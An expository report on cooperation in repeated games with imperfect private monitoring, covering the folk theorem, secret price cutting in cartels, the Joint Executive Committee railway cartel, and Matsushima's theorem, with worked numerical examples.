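# Cooperation in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring

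## The repeated game and what each player can see

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same parties face the same choice again and again, and each can base its current action on what it has learned about the others. Economists use such games to study cartels, partnerships, informal insurance and the credibility of governments. The parties have typically made a promise that no court will enforce. All of them gain if everyone keeps it, but each gains more by quietly breaking it, and the only penalty is what the others may do later.

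Under *imperfect private monitoring*, no player directly sees whether the others kept the promise. Each has its own noisy evidence, which the others cannot see. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) gives collusion under secret price-cutting and the exchange of goods of uncertain quality as applications. When a cartel member's sales drop, it may have lost customers to a rival's hidden discount or had a bad month. The rival does not know the firm's sales figures.

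### The standard game

The *stage game* is the game the players play in a single period. The usual choice, and the one used throughout this report, is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (keeps the promise) or defects (breaks it). The entries are one player's payoffs. The game is symmetric, so the other player's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
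|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −l = −0.5 |
| **Defect** | 1 + g = 1.5 | 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both equal 0.5 unless stated otherwise. With these values, a player gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who meet once therefore both defect and get 0, though each would get 1 if both cooperated. If they play repeatedly and take turns defecting against a cooperator, each averages 0.5 per period, which is still less than the 1 from mutual cooperation.

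Other work uses the same payoffs on a different scale. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, convert every prisoner's dilemma to the form used here by subtracting the payoff from mutual defection and dividing by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The partnership game that Wolitzky (2024) uses for teaching in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* has payoffs of 2, 3, −1 and 0, twice those in the table above. Roth and Murnighan's 1978 laboratory experiment, one of the first on repeated games, also had g = l = 0.5 after this conversion.

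### Patience, and the threat of permanent punishment

Players care about the future, but less than about the present. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away has weight δ², and so on. If a player earns u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, its payoff from the whole game is

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

Multiplying the sum by 1 − δ makes it a weighted average, so permanent mutual cooperation is worth 1 and permanent mutual defection is worth 0.

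The weights 1, δ, δ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − δ), which is the *effective horizon*, or roughly the number of periods that matter to the player. It is 10 periods at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. The value of δ depends on the length of a period. A firm that discounts money at 5 percent a year has a δ of about 0.95 if it can react to its rivals once a year, and about 0.999 if it can react every week, though it also learns less in a week than in a year.

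The discount factor δ can reflect the players' impatience or the probability that the relationship lasts another period. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) note that the two interpretations are equivalent in theory, and experimenters rely on this when they let a random draw end the game. The theory requires that the game either never end or end at an uncertain time. If both players know which period is the last, they both defect in it, since nothing follows. Then they have nothing to lose by defecting in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

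Suppose now that each player sees exactly what the other did. Both adopt the simplest *trigger strategy*, which is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect for ever afterwards. A player who keeps cooperating collects 1 in every period, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − δ). A player who defects collects 1 + g once and nothing after that. Cooperation is the better choice when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

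In the standard game the threshold for δ is 0.5/1.5, or one third. This is an effective horizon of 1.5 periods, so cooperation requires little patience. At δ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 10 and defection is worth 1.5. The threat is also credible, because the best reply to someone who will defect for ever is to defect as well. The loss l does not affect the threshold, since a player who trusts the other to follow the strategy never expects to cooperate while the other defects.

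Strictly speaking, a player also needs to know something about the other's patience. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that predictions in this field generally rest on common knowledge of the exact discount factor, which they call "undoubtedly a strong assumption". With perfect observation the assumption matters little, because both players need only know that δ lies above the threshold.

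### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain other outcomes besides permanent cooperation, which two definitions help describe. A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if some pattern of play produces it on average. Each player also has a lowest average payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the standard game this payoff is 0, because a player can get no more than 0 if the other always defects, and never gets less than 0 if it always defects itself.

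According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give everyone more than their floor. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved this for players who discount the future and see each other's actions. Their proof covers all two-player games, and games with more players under a condition that most of them meet. James Friedman had earlier shown that players can sustain any payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin needed harsher threats, but in many games the harshest punishment also lowers the punishers' own payoffs. They therefore made the punishment temporary and had players who failed to carry it out punished in turn. Friedman's threat is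 enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the stage-game equilibrium and also gives each player their floor.

The range of outcomes is very wide. Patient players can sustain an arrangement in which one may break the promise every fifth period and the other tolerates it, with average payoffs of about 1.1 and 0.7 respectively. Players can also defect forever, however patient they are. The economist Jean Tirole, quoted by Dal Bó and Fréchette, called this multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches". The folk theorem therefore shows which outcomes are possible, but gives no reason to expect cooperation in a particular case. Anyone who assumes cooperation whenever the theorem permits it is also assuming something about how the players choose among equilibria.

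### Perfect, public and private monitoring

So far the players have seen each other's actions. Wolitzky sorts repeated games by what the players observe at the end of each period.

Under *perfect monitoring* everyone sees every action. Two shops that post their prices in facing windows are in this position.

Under *public monitoring* everyone sees the same signal, which may be noisy. In Wolitzky's example, firms each choose how much to produce and then observe the market price. The price depends on everyone's output and on a random shock to demand, so a low price may mean that somebody overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms can't tell which, but they all know that all of them saw the low price.

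Under *private monitoring*, each player sees only its own signal. George Stigler described the standard case in 1964, in which firms set prices and then observe only their own sales. One firm can have a terrible month while its rival has a normal one, and neither learns of the difference.

Two numbers describe the quality of a signal that is either good or bad. The *false-alarm rate* α is the probability of a bad signal when the other player cooperated, and the *detection rate* β is the probability of a bad signal when it defected. (With a public signal, these are the probabilities when everyone cooperated and when one player defected.) The signal is useful only if β differs from α. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, a partner that always cooperates still produces a bad signal in one period out of ten on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten periods is about 65 percent.

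In these models, the entries in the payoff table are averages. A player's actual earnings in a period depend only on its own action and its own signal, so it learns nothing from its earnings that it didn't already know from the signal. This holds even though a defection lowers the victim's average payoff from 1 to −0.5. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, for example, a cooperating player could earn 1.3 after a good signal and −1.7 after a bad one. This averages 1 against a cooperator (0.9 × 1.3 − 0.1 × 1.7) and −0.5 against a defector (0.4 × 1.3 − 0.6 × 1.7), as the table requires.

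### How far the players' evidence agrees

Much of the theory depends on how closely the players' private signals are related. Signals are *conditionally independent* if, once the actions are fixed, one player's signal carries no information about another's. This is roughly true of two firms whose sales fluctuate with demand from separate groups of customers. At the opposite end is *almost-public monitoring*, where the players nearly always see the same thing, like two firms that read the same price report and occasionally misread it. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) defines it by comparison with a game that has a public signal. Each player translates its private signal into a value of the public one. The monitoring is almost public if the players all arrive at any given value about as often as it would occur in the public game,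 and if each player, whatever value it arrived at, can be nearly certain that the others arrived at the same one.

The difference is easiest to see in an example. Both players cooperate, and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 in all three rows.

| Monitoring | Both see good | Signals differ | Both see bad | Chance that the other saw bad, if you did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
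| Almost public | 0.895 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Conditionally independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A player looking only at its own signals could not tell which row applies. But in the almost-public case, a player who sees a bad signal can infer that the other player probably saw one too, while under conditional independence the chance stays at 10 percent. Even very accurate signals, such as those with a false-alarm rate of one in a million, can be conditionally independent.

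Many models also assume that signals have *full support*, meaning that every signal is possible after every combination of actions. With two signals, this requires α and β to lie strictly between 0 and 1. No signal then proves whether anyone cheated, so a player who is sure that its partner has not cheated can attribute any run of bad signals to chance.

### What counts as an equilibrium

A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action, or a lottery over actions, for every history that the player might have observed. Strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weak test because it permits threats that nobody would carry out. If a threat works, the player never has to act on it, so the strategy can pass the test even if acting on the threat would leave the player worse off.

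With perfect monitoring, the remedy is to require a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those that should never occur. This requirement is called *subgame perfection*, and Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem holds for equilibria that satisfy it. It needs a moment at which all players agree on what has happened, so that the rest of the game can be treated as a separate game. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) explains that there is no such moment under imperfect monitoring, because histories are no longer common knowledge.

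The usual replacement is *sequential equilibrium*, which Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced in *Sequential Equilibria*. It consists of strategies and beliefs. At each point, a player has a private history of its own past actions and signals, and a belief about the others' private histories. Its plan must be optimal from that point on, given that belief. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies. *Bounding Equilibrium Payoffs in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2016) uses a version in which consistent beliefs are the limit of those given by Bayes' rule when every player takes every action with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. These small probabilities let a player form a sensible belief even after something that the strategies rule out.

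### The fresh start, and how private histories destroy it

Checking an infinite plan is manageable because the game never changes. With perfect monitoring, the players face the same infinite game in every period, whatever has happened before, and their play from that period on must itself be an equilibrium of that game.

The same trick works for a public signal if the players use *public strategies*, which depend on past public signals alone. Each player still knows one thing that the others don't, its own past actions, but if nobody's plan depends on them this knowledge is irrelevant. Take α = 0.1, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and let both players cooperate until the first bad public signal and defect for ever after it. Call the value of the relationship before any bad signal v. It must satisfy

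v = (1 − δ) × 1 + δ[(1 − α)v + α × 0].

The v on the right is the value of the future after a good signal, which returns the players to where they began. Solving gives v = 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and false alarms account for the whole shortfall from 1. A player who defects once gets 0.1 × 1.5 now, and cooperation continues with probability 0.4, for a total of about 0.34, which is less than the 0.53 from cooperating. After a bad signal both players defect, and neither can gain by doing otherwise, which completes the check.

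Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti turned this into a general method in 1990. For each payoff in a bounded set, they looked for actions today and a promised payoff for tomorrow after each public signal. Today's payoff and the promised payoffs must average out to the original payoff, nobody can gain by deviating today, and every promised payoff must also lie in the set. If these conditions can be met for every payoff in the set, then all of them are equilibrium payoffs. Game theorists call a problem that can be broken down this way *recursive*.

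With private signals there is no longer a single v. A player that has just seen a bad signal wants to know whether the other is still cooperating. That depends on the other's signals, which the first player has not seen, and on what the other believes about the first player's signals. With two actions and two signals, a player's own action and signal can combine in four ways each period, so after ten periods each player has one of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 private histories. To find its best action, a player has to weigh the histories the other might have, whose number quadruples each period. The two players also hold different beliefs, so their plans from then on need not even be best replies to each other in the ordinary sense. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, the key difficulty of the field is that no large class of equilibria under private monitoring is recursive in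 the way that equilibria in public strategies are.

Amarante (2003), in *Recursive structure and equilibria in games with private monitoring*, argued against the common view that these games lack a recursive structure, and gave a recursive description of all the equilibrium payoffs. But as Sugaya and Wolitzky point out, his description has to keep track of the full set of histories, which grows with every period, so it is not as compact as the description for public monitoring. They regard it as a major open question whether any tractable structure exists.

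Besides having a million histories to compute over, players with private signals may not know when to start or stop punishing. A public signal avoids this problem because everyone sees the trigger for punishment at the same time, but when signals are private, one player may think it is time to punish while the other has seen nothing wrong. This raises the question of what outcomes the players can sustain when none of them knows what the others have seen.

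## Secret price cutting and price wars

Economists first met this problem when studying cartels. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that the firms in an industry would like to agree on a high price and share the profits, and asked why only some succeed. He argued that a cartel has to police its members, and that its ability to do so depends on its information. A secret discount is profitable only until the other firms find out and match it. A cartel that detects discounts slowly therefore has to settle for a price only slightly above the competitive one, where firms gain less by cheating.

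### Lost customers as evidence

Discounts to many small buyers are hard to hide. If a rival has a 1 in 100 chance of learning of each discount, a firm that offers it to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and with 1,000 customers exposure is practically certain. Discounts to a few large buyers are easier to hide and can still bring in a lot of business. The seller will deny the discount or disguise it as something other than a lower price. Buyers learn to keep quiet about good offers, and some invent offers to test other sellers. Stigler concluded that a firm must detect cheating mainly by watching customers switch sellers, because a discount that shifts no business doesn't benefit the cheater.

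Customers also move for reasons of their own, so a firm that loses some may only have been unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly (2010)* compares the firm to a dice player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 and loses 20. With fair dice, a player loses at least 20 rounds in 50 about 8 percent of the time, at least 40 in 100 about 2 percent of the time, and at least 400 in 1,000 less than once in a billion times. The player can tell bad luck from loaded dice after enough rounds, but may lose a lot of money first.

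In Stigler's model, all sellers are the same size and so are all buyers. A firm suspects a rival if the number of customers it loses and the number of those who go to that rival are both at least one standard deviation above normal. Stigler put the chance of both happening by accident at about 10 percent. (If the counts are normally distributed, the upper tails alone give closer to 2.5 percent.) He then calculated how much business a price cutter could win from each rival without arousing suspicion. The table uses his figures for a market in which 90 percent of buyers normally stay with their supplier. The last two columns multiply the gain from one rival by the number of rivals.

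| Sellers | Gain from each rival, 100 buyers | Gain from all rivals, 100 buyers | Gain from all rivals, 400 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 22% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 49% | 22% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 105% | 46% |

The gains are percentages of the price cutter's average sales. A price cutter can take about the same amount from each rival however many there are, so its total gain grows with the number of sellers. With 20 sellers and 100 buyers, a firm could double its sales before any single rival had grounds for suspicion. More buyers reduce the undetected gain, because random variation in sales is proportionally smaller when there are more of them. Quadrupling the number of buyers roughly halves the gain.

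Rivals can detect secret price cuts better by pooling what they know. In the market with ten sellers and 100 buyers, the gain a cheater can make undetected falls from about 49 percent to about 29 percent if its nine rivals compare their losses. Stigler noted that pooling has limits, since one of the firms in the pool may be the cheater.

He also concluded that cartels can most easily exploit governments that open sealed bids in public, since every rival sees the winning price. He thought collusion was hardest where the large buyers keep changing, as in construction, because firms cannot tell which of them a new buyer should have gone to. Cartels can prevent much of the secret price cutting by fixing market shares and inspecting output, or by assigning each buyer to one seller, but antitrust authorities can detect these arrangements more easily.

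Stigler's own evidence was modest. In 1939, American steel buyers paid on average 8.8 percent less than the list price for cold-rolled strip, the least concentrated of the eight steel products he examined, and 3.2 percent less for structural shapes, the most concentrated. Across 17 industries, profits rose with concentration only where the four largest firms had more than about 80 percent of output. He called such results "fairly favorable" but not strong support, and they fit any theory in which competition increases with the number of firms. Although policing is difficult, many cartels survive, as Levenstein and Suslow (2006) concluded in *What Determines Cartel Success?* after reviewing a wide range of empirical studies.

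### One price that everyone sees

Stigler worked out when a firm should become suspicious, but did not derive the firm's equilibrium response. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, derived one by changing what the firms observe. Their firms choose their output secretly and then all see the same market price, as in the earlier example of public monitoring.

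The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm limits its output to an agreed quantity. If the price falls below it, they all switch to the quantities they would produce without a cartel, where each firm's output is its best reply to the others'. After a fixed number of periods they return to the agreed quantities, regardless of prices in the meantime. A firm that overproduces in normal times earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. The cartel has to choose its quantities, trigger price and length of punishment so that the immediate profit each firm would gain from producing slightly more equals the future profit it would expect to lose.

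In this equilibrium, no firm cheats. Each firm can work out that the others are complying, so it infers from a low price only that demand was weak. Price wars still break out, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. Green and Porter give the example of a market in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and a war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. On their account, the wars may be what holds the cartel together. Observers had usually read price wars as signs that a cartel was collapsing, and some had argued that the authorities need not intervene in an industry where collusion was already failing.

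Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that the firms can achieve the best symmetric outcome with only two levels of output, without varying the punishment according to how far the price falls.

The public price removes the hardest part of Stigler's problem. Green and Porter's firms always agree on whether a price war is due, so their model doesn't address how to coordinate a punishment when only some firms have seen the evidence. It also leaves out the fact that a firm that loses customers can often see which rival gained them, whereas a low market price doesn't show which firm cut its price. Green and Porter acknowledge that a model in which firms watch their own market shares would be closer to Stigler's.

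### What false alarms cost

In the standard game, we can calculate exactly how much these needless wars reduce payoffs. Suppose both players see one public signal with false-alarm rate α and detection rate β. The trigger strategy in the previous section punished the first bad signal with permanent defection, which was harsher than necessary, and gave each player about 0.53 at α = 0.1, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9.

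Let v be the best average payoff the players can both get if their strategies treat them alike after every signal and neither mixes cooperation with defection. They start by cooperating. After a good signal the future is worth at most v, since v is the best there is, and after a bad signal its value falls to some lower amount w for both. A player who defects gains g today and raises the chance of a bad signal by β − α. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

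δ(β − α)(v − w) ≥ (1 − δ)g.

The players waste least if they make the punishment just large enough, so that the two sides are equal. The value of the relationship is

v = (1 − δ) + δv − αδ(v − w),

where the last term is the expected cost of false alarms. The first condition, with equality, makes δ(v − w) equal to (1 − δ)g/(β − α). Substituting this and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = 1 − αg/(β − α).

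The players can use a public lottery to make the punishment the right size. After a bad signal, they defect forever with some probability and otherwise keep cooperating. In the earlier example, a probability of about 12 percent is enough, and each player's payoff rises from 0.53 to 0.9.

The punishment cannot take away more than the whole value of the relationship, so v − w can be at most v. This sets a minimum for δ. With g = 0.5, the results are:

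| False-alarm rate α | Detection rate β | Best symmetric payoff | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The first and last rows have the same false-alarm rate, but false alarms reduce payoffs nine times as much in the last, because punishments must be severe enough to make up for defections that go unnoticed, and more go unnoticed there. When defection raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points, each punishment must take away about 1.1 periods' worth of mutual cooperation to cancel a gain of 0.5. When defection raises it by only 5 points, each must take away 10 periods' worth. Players who have done nothing wrong face that punishment in one period out of 20, so they lose an average of 0.056 per period in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

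Once δ is above the minimum, more patience does not help, since δ does not appear in the formula. A smaller fall in average payoff is enough to deter a more patient player, but that player also gives more weight to future false alarms, and the two effects cancel. The ratio of β to α matters instead, and it is 10 in the first row and 2 in the last. If the ratio is at most 1 + g, which is 1.5 in the standard game, the players cannot cooperate in this way.

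*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that "more patient" could refer to: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. These have the same effect under perfect monitoring, but their effects can differ when signals are noisy. A lower interest rate raises δ without changing the signals. A shorter period also raises δ, but it leaves less time for evidence to build up, which can bring β closer to α.

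### Punishing the innocent, or finding the culprit

To sustain cooperation, players must punish each other after a bad signal, even when both know that neither has cheated. If each expected the other to overlook the signal, defection would carry no penalty and both would defect from the start.

The waste arises because a single signal that doesn't distinguish between the players means both must be punished at once. Suppose instead that there are two public signals, one about each player's conduct, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1 for each. A player whose signal is bad pays the other a fine of 10, which is just enough to deter defection. Each player then pays an average of 0.5 per period because of false alarms, but also receives 0.5 from the other's fines, and so keeps the full payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 under joint punishment.

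Players who cannot pay each other money can compensate each other through their actions. A player suspected of defecting can cooperate for a time while the other defects. Compared with mutual cooperation, this lowers the suspect's payoff by 1.5 per period and raises the other player's by 0.5, so a third of the suspect's loss goes to the other player. Mutual defection lowers both payoffs by 1.

In some markets, firms can collude only if punishments distinguish between them. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, studied firms that hide their prices but know one another's sales, which is closer to Stigler's setting than a public market price. Total demand in their main model is fixed. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either one's share of the market exceeds 70 percent. A firm that secretly cuts its price is more likely to exceed 70 percent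 itself, but its rival becomes less likely to do so. For small price cuts the two effects cancel, so cheating does not make a war more likely, and no punishment that treats the firms alike can sustain a price above the competitive one. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that the firms can collude if those that sold more than their quota compensate those that sold less. The citric acid cartel, one of several that exchanged sales figures, arranged this compensation through sales between its members.

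### The railway cartel of the 1880s

The best-known field test of these ideas concerns the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel was legal at the time and set both an official rate and each member's share of the traffic. In a lecture on the case, Ellison (2022) describes how Albert Fink, who ran the cartel, had clerks count the railcars leaving Chicago. The members therefore knew how much grain each of them carried, but not whether a rival had secretly charged less than the official rate.

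Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data on a railway cartel from 1880 to 1886 to ask whether prices switched between collusion and price wars. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, the data cover 328 weeks, when the cartel had three to five railways. The official rate varied from 12.5 to 40 cents per 100 pounds. Reports in the trade press classed about 62 percent of the weeks as cooperative.

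Porter estimated one equation for the demand for rail transport and another for the price the railways set. To separate the two, he needed something that shifted one without directly affecting the other. When the Great Lakes were free of ice, ships took some of the grain, which reduced demand for the railways. A price war changed the price the railways set but affected demand only through that price. Porter first used the press reports to identify the wars. He then treated the wars as unobserved and used a statistical model to classify each week as war or cooperation, depending on which fit the data better. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, developed a method that uses the press reports while allowing for mistakes in them, and also found that the railways had reverted to noncooperative behavior.

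When Porter used the press reports to classify the weeks, he estimated that prices were about 46 percent higher in cooperative weeks than in price wars. When the model classified the weeks, the difference was about 72 percent, and the model explained 86 percent of the variation in prices, up from 32 percent. About a quarter of the weeks fell into price wars. At the start of the first war, the official rate dropped from 35 to 16 cents, which no plausible change in costs could explain. Porter rejected the hypothesis that there was no switching between cooperation and price wars.

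This is strong evidence of price wars, but weaker evidence for Green and Porter's explanation of them. Prices would also have switched between two levels if members really had cheated and the cartel had broken down and re-formed. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about what set off the wars.

In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) reanalyzed Porter's data, letting unusually strong or weak demand in one week carry over into the next and letting the chance of a price war depend on whether one was already under way. This resolved a puzzle in Porter's results. Porter had estimated that a 1 percent rise in price reduced demand by only 0.8 percent, in which case the cartel could have earned more by charging more. Ellison's estimate was 1.8 percent, which implied that the cartel's profit margin in cooperative weeks was about 85 percent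 of a monopolist's, if prices in the wars just covered costs. His estimates also imply that cooperative spells lasted about 38 weeks on average and wars about 14, so the wars were long episodes, as the theory requires.

The results on triggers were less clear. Secret price cutting may make total shipments or the cheater's share unusually high, and both signs seemed to make a war more likely. But the effects were only marginally significant and too small to deter cheating. Ellison says in his lecture that a railway could have gained perhaps 10 percent in market share while raising the probability of a war by only a few percentage points. Either Fink was too slow to punish and the members cheated, or he was watching something that is poorly measured in the data. With only 8 to 11 wars to study, it is hard to say which. Ellison also looked for periods of suspiciously high demand and found suggestive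 evidence that members had given secret discounts, which never happens in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Historians cannot observe such discounts directly, though experimenters can in the laboratory.

Other explanations have some support. Rotemberg and Saloner argue that undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, so a cartel has to lower its prices in booms, and they cite the railways of the 1880s as an example. Ellison compared the two theories and found some support for Green and Porter's. Mariuzzo and Walsh later added data on grain prices and found a role for both. The railways adjusted their margins to predictable changes in demand, while unexpected movements in the New York grain price set off the periods of instability. *The JEC Revisited (2009)* attributes the breakdowns partly to the railways' heavy debts, and notes that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors,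 had no breakdowns in the same period.

At most, the railways provide evidence about public signals. Fink's counts gave all the members the same figures, so they could all recognize the same grounds for a price war. In Stigler's market, a firm that loses customers has to decide whether to start a price war based on evidence its rivals have never seen.

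## Why trigger strategies fail when signals are private, and what beliefs can restore

A game of only two periods, which Wolitzky uses for teaching, is enough to show how private signals undermine cooperation.

In the first period, two players play a prisoner's dilemma with twice the payoffs of the standard game. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the victim gets −1. The second period stands for the whole future of the relationship. Each player chooses Reward or Punish, and the entries are one player's payoffs:

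| | The other chooses Reward | The other chooses Punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | 3 | 0 |
| **Punish** | 0 | 1 |

In the second period, each player wants to match the other's choice, so there is a good equilibrium where both choose Reward and get 3 each, and a bad one where both choose Punish and get 1 each. A player who expects the other to choose Reward with probability x gets 3x on average from Reward and 1 − x from Punish, so Reward is better if x is above one quarter and Punish is better if x is below. Each player's payoff from the whole game is the sum of the payoffs from the two periods.

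The players hope to use the second period to enforce cooperation in the first. They plan to cooperate, then choose Reward after a good signal and Punish after a bad one. A signal is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperated and 0.9 if at least one defected.

### The plan works if the players see nearly the same thing

With a public signal, each player knows what the other has seen and therefore what the other will choose, so each does best to match that choice. A player who cooperates in the first period expects a total payoff of 2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.8, while one who defects expects 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.2, so both players cooperate in the first period.

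The plan also works with almost-public signals. In the earlier example, where the two players' signals differ 1 percent of the time, a player who sees a bad signal is 95 percent sure that the other saw one too. That player expects a payoff of 0.95 from Punish and 0.15 from Reward, so it punishes. If the signals agree as often after a defection as after cooperation, cooperating is worth 4.78 and defecting 4.18.

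### The plan fails if the signals are independent

Now let the signals be conditionally independent, with the same error rates. Suppose both players intend to follow the plan, and one of them cooperates and then sees a bad signal.

This player knows the other's plan, so it is certain that the other cooperated and that the bad signal was noise. The player also cooperated, so the other saw a good signal with probability 0.9. The player's own bad signal does not change that probability, because the signals are independent. It therefore expects the other to choose Reward with probability 0.9. Its expected payoff is 2.7 from Reward and 0.1 from Punish, so it ignores the signal and chooses Reward.

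The other player can anticipate that a bad signal will bring no punishment. Defecting in the first period then yields 3 + 3 = 6, while cooperating yields 2 + 3 = 5, so that player defects and the plan fails.

More accurate signals do not help unless they are perfect. If false alarms occur one time in a million, a player who sees one is 99.9999 percent sure that the other saw a good signal, and has even less reason to punish. With perfect signals the plan works, because only a defection can produce a bad signal and both players know that it has occurred. Wolitzky proves that with independent signals and any false alarms, both players defect in the first period of every *strict* equilibrium, meaning one in which a player loses by changing its strategy. However rare errors are, a player who is certain of its partner's plan considers a defection impossible, and so blames every bad signal on an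 error.

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, asked how correlated errors must be for such a plan to work. In their model, two traders exchange fruit that sometimes spoils on the way, and each knows only what it sent and received. If the correlation between the errors is below a certain threshold, the plan fails once errors are rare enough.

The same calculation applies to the two-period example. A player who sees a bad signal will punish only if they believe the chance that the other player saw a good one is at most one quarter. With an error rate of 10 percent and a correlation of ρ between the signals after mutual cooperation, that chance is 0.9(1 − ρ), so ρ must be at least 0.72. As errors become rarer, the required correlation rises toward 0.75. At a correlation of 0.74, the plan works when the error rate is 10 percent but fails when it is 1 percent.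 Bhaskar and van Damme point out that this cannot happen with public signals, where reducing noise never removes a payoff that the players could already reach.

### Matsushima's theorem

Hitoshi Matsushima showed in *On the theory of repeated games with private information. I* (1991) that the same problem can rule out cooperation in an infinitely repeated game, even if the players monitor each other almost perfectly. Wolitzky's general form of the theorem has five assumptions.

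| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| Players use pure strategies (no randomizing) | Each player is certain what the other did, so its signal cannot change its mind |
| Full support | Every signal can occur when nobody deviates, so no signal disproves that certainty |
| Conditional independence | A player's signal carries no information about the other's signal |
| No reaction to irrelevant information | A player with the same beliefs after two different histories continues in the same way after both |
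| The stage game has a single Nash equilibrium, in pure strategies | Players who consider only the current period can settle on only one outcome |

Under these assumptions, the players repeat the stage-game equilibrium in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, they always defect.

The proof begins with the first period. The first three assumptions imply that a player's beliefs about the other's private history do not depend on its first-period signal. The fourth implies that its play from the second period on does not depend on that signal either. The other player's first action therefore has no effect on how it is treated later, so each player does what is best for the first period alone. The fifth assumption implies that this is the stage-game equilibrium. The same argument applies to each later period in turn.

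A player whose beliefs haven't changed faces the same problem as before, but if it is indifferent between two ways of continuing, it loses nothing by letting an irrelevant signal decide between them. The fourth assumption rules this out. Matsushima (2001), in *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring*, later proved a folk theorem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with pure strategies and conditionally independent signals, so those two assumptions cannot produce the impossibility without the fourth. Belief-free equilibria, the subject of the next section, rely on this kind of indifference. The other way to avoid the impossibility is to give the players a real reason to doubt each other.

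### Doubt makes a bad signal informative

In the two-period game with independent signals and an error rate of 10 percent, suppose each player privately picks one of two plans at random. With probability 0.67, the player follows the original plan. Otherwise, the player defects and then chooses Punish.

A player following the original plan can now learn something from a bad signal. Of 100 possible partners, 67 cooperate and 33 defect. The cooperators produce about 6.7 bad signals and the defectors about 29.7, so the chance that a partner who produced a bad signal had cooperated is

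6.7/(6.7 + 29.7), or about 18 percent.

Even a partner who cooperated will choose Reward only if it saw a good signal itself, which has probability 0.9. After a bad signal, the player therefore expects Reward with a probability of about 0.17, below the threshold of one quarter, so it prefers to punish and the threat is now credible. After a good signal, it expects Reward with a probability of about 0.85 and prefers to choose Reward too.

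Players are willing to randomize between the original plan and defecting only if both have the same expected payoff. Against a partner who follows the original plan, following it yields 4.44 and defecting yields 3.9. Against a defector, following it yields −0.1 and defecting yields 1. The expected payoffs are equal when the partner follows the original plan with probability 0.67.

Bhaskar and van Damme, who devised this kind of equilibrium, summarize it as "cooperation requires defection". The defection substantially reduces the players' payoffs, as the calculations below show for the example.

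| Error rate | Lottery | Probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0.67 | 2.95 |
| 1% | No | 0.52 | 2.54 |
| 1% | Yes | 0.90 | 4.55 |

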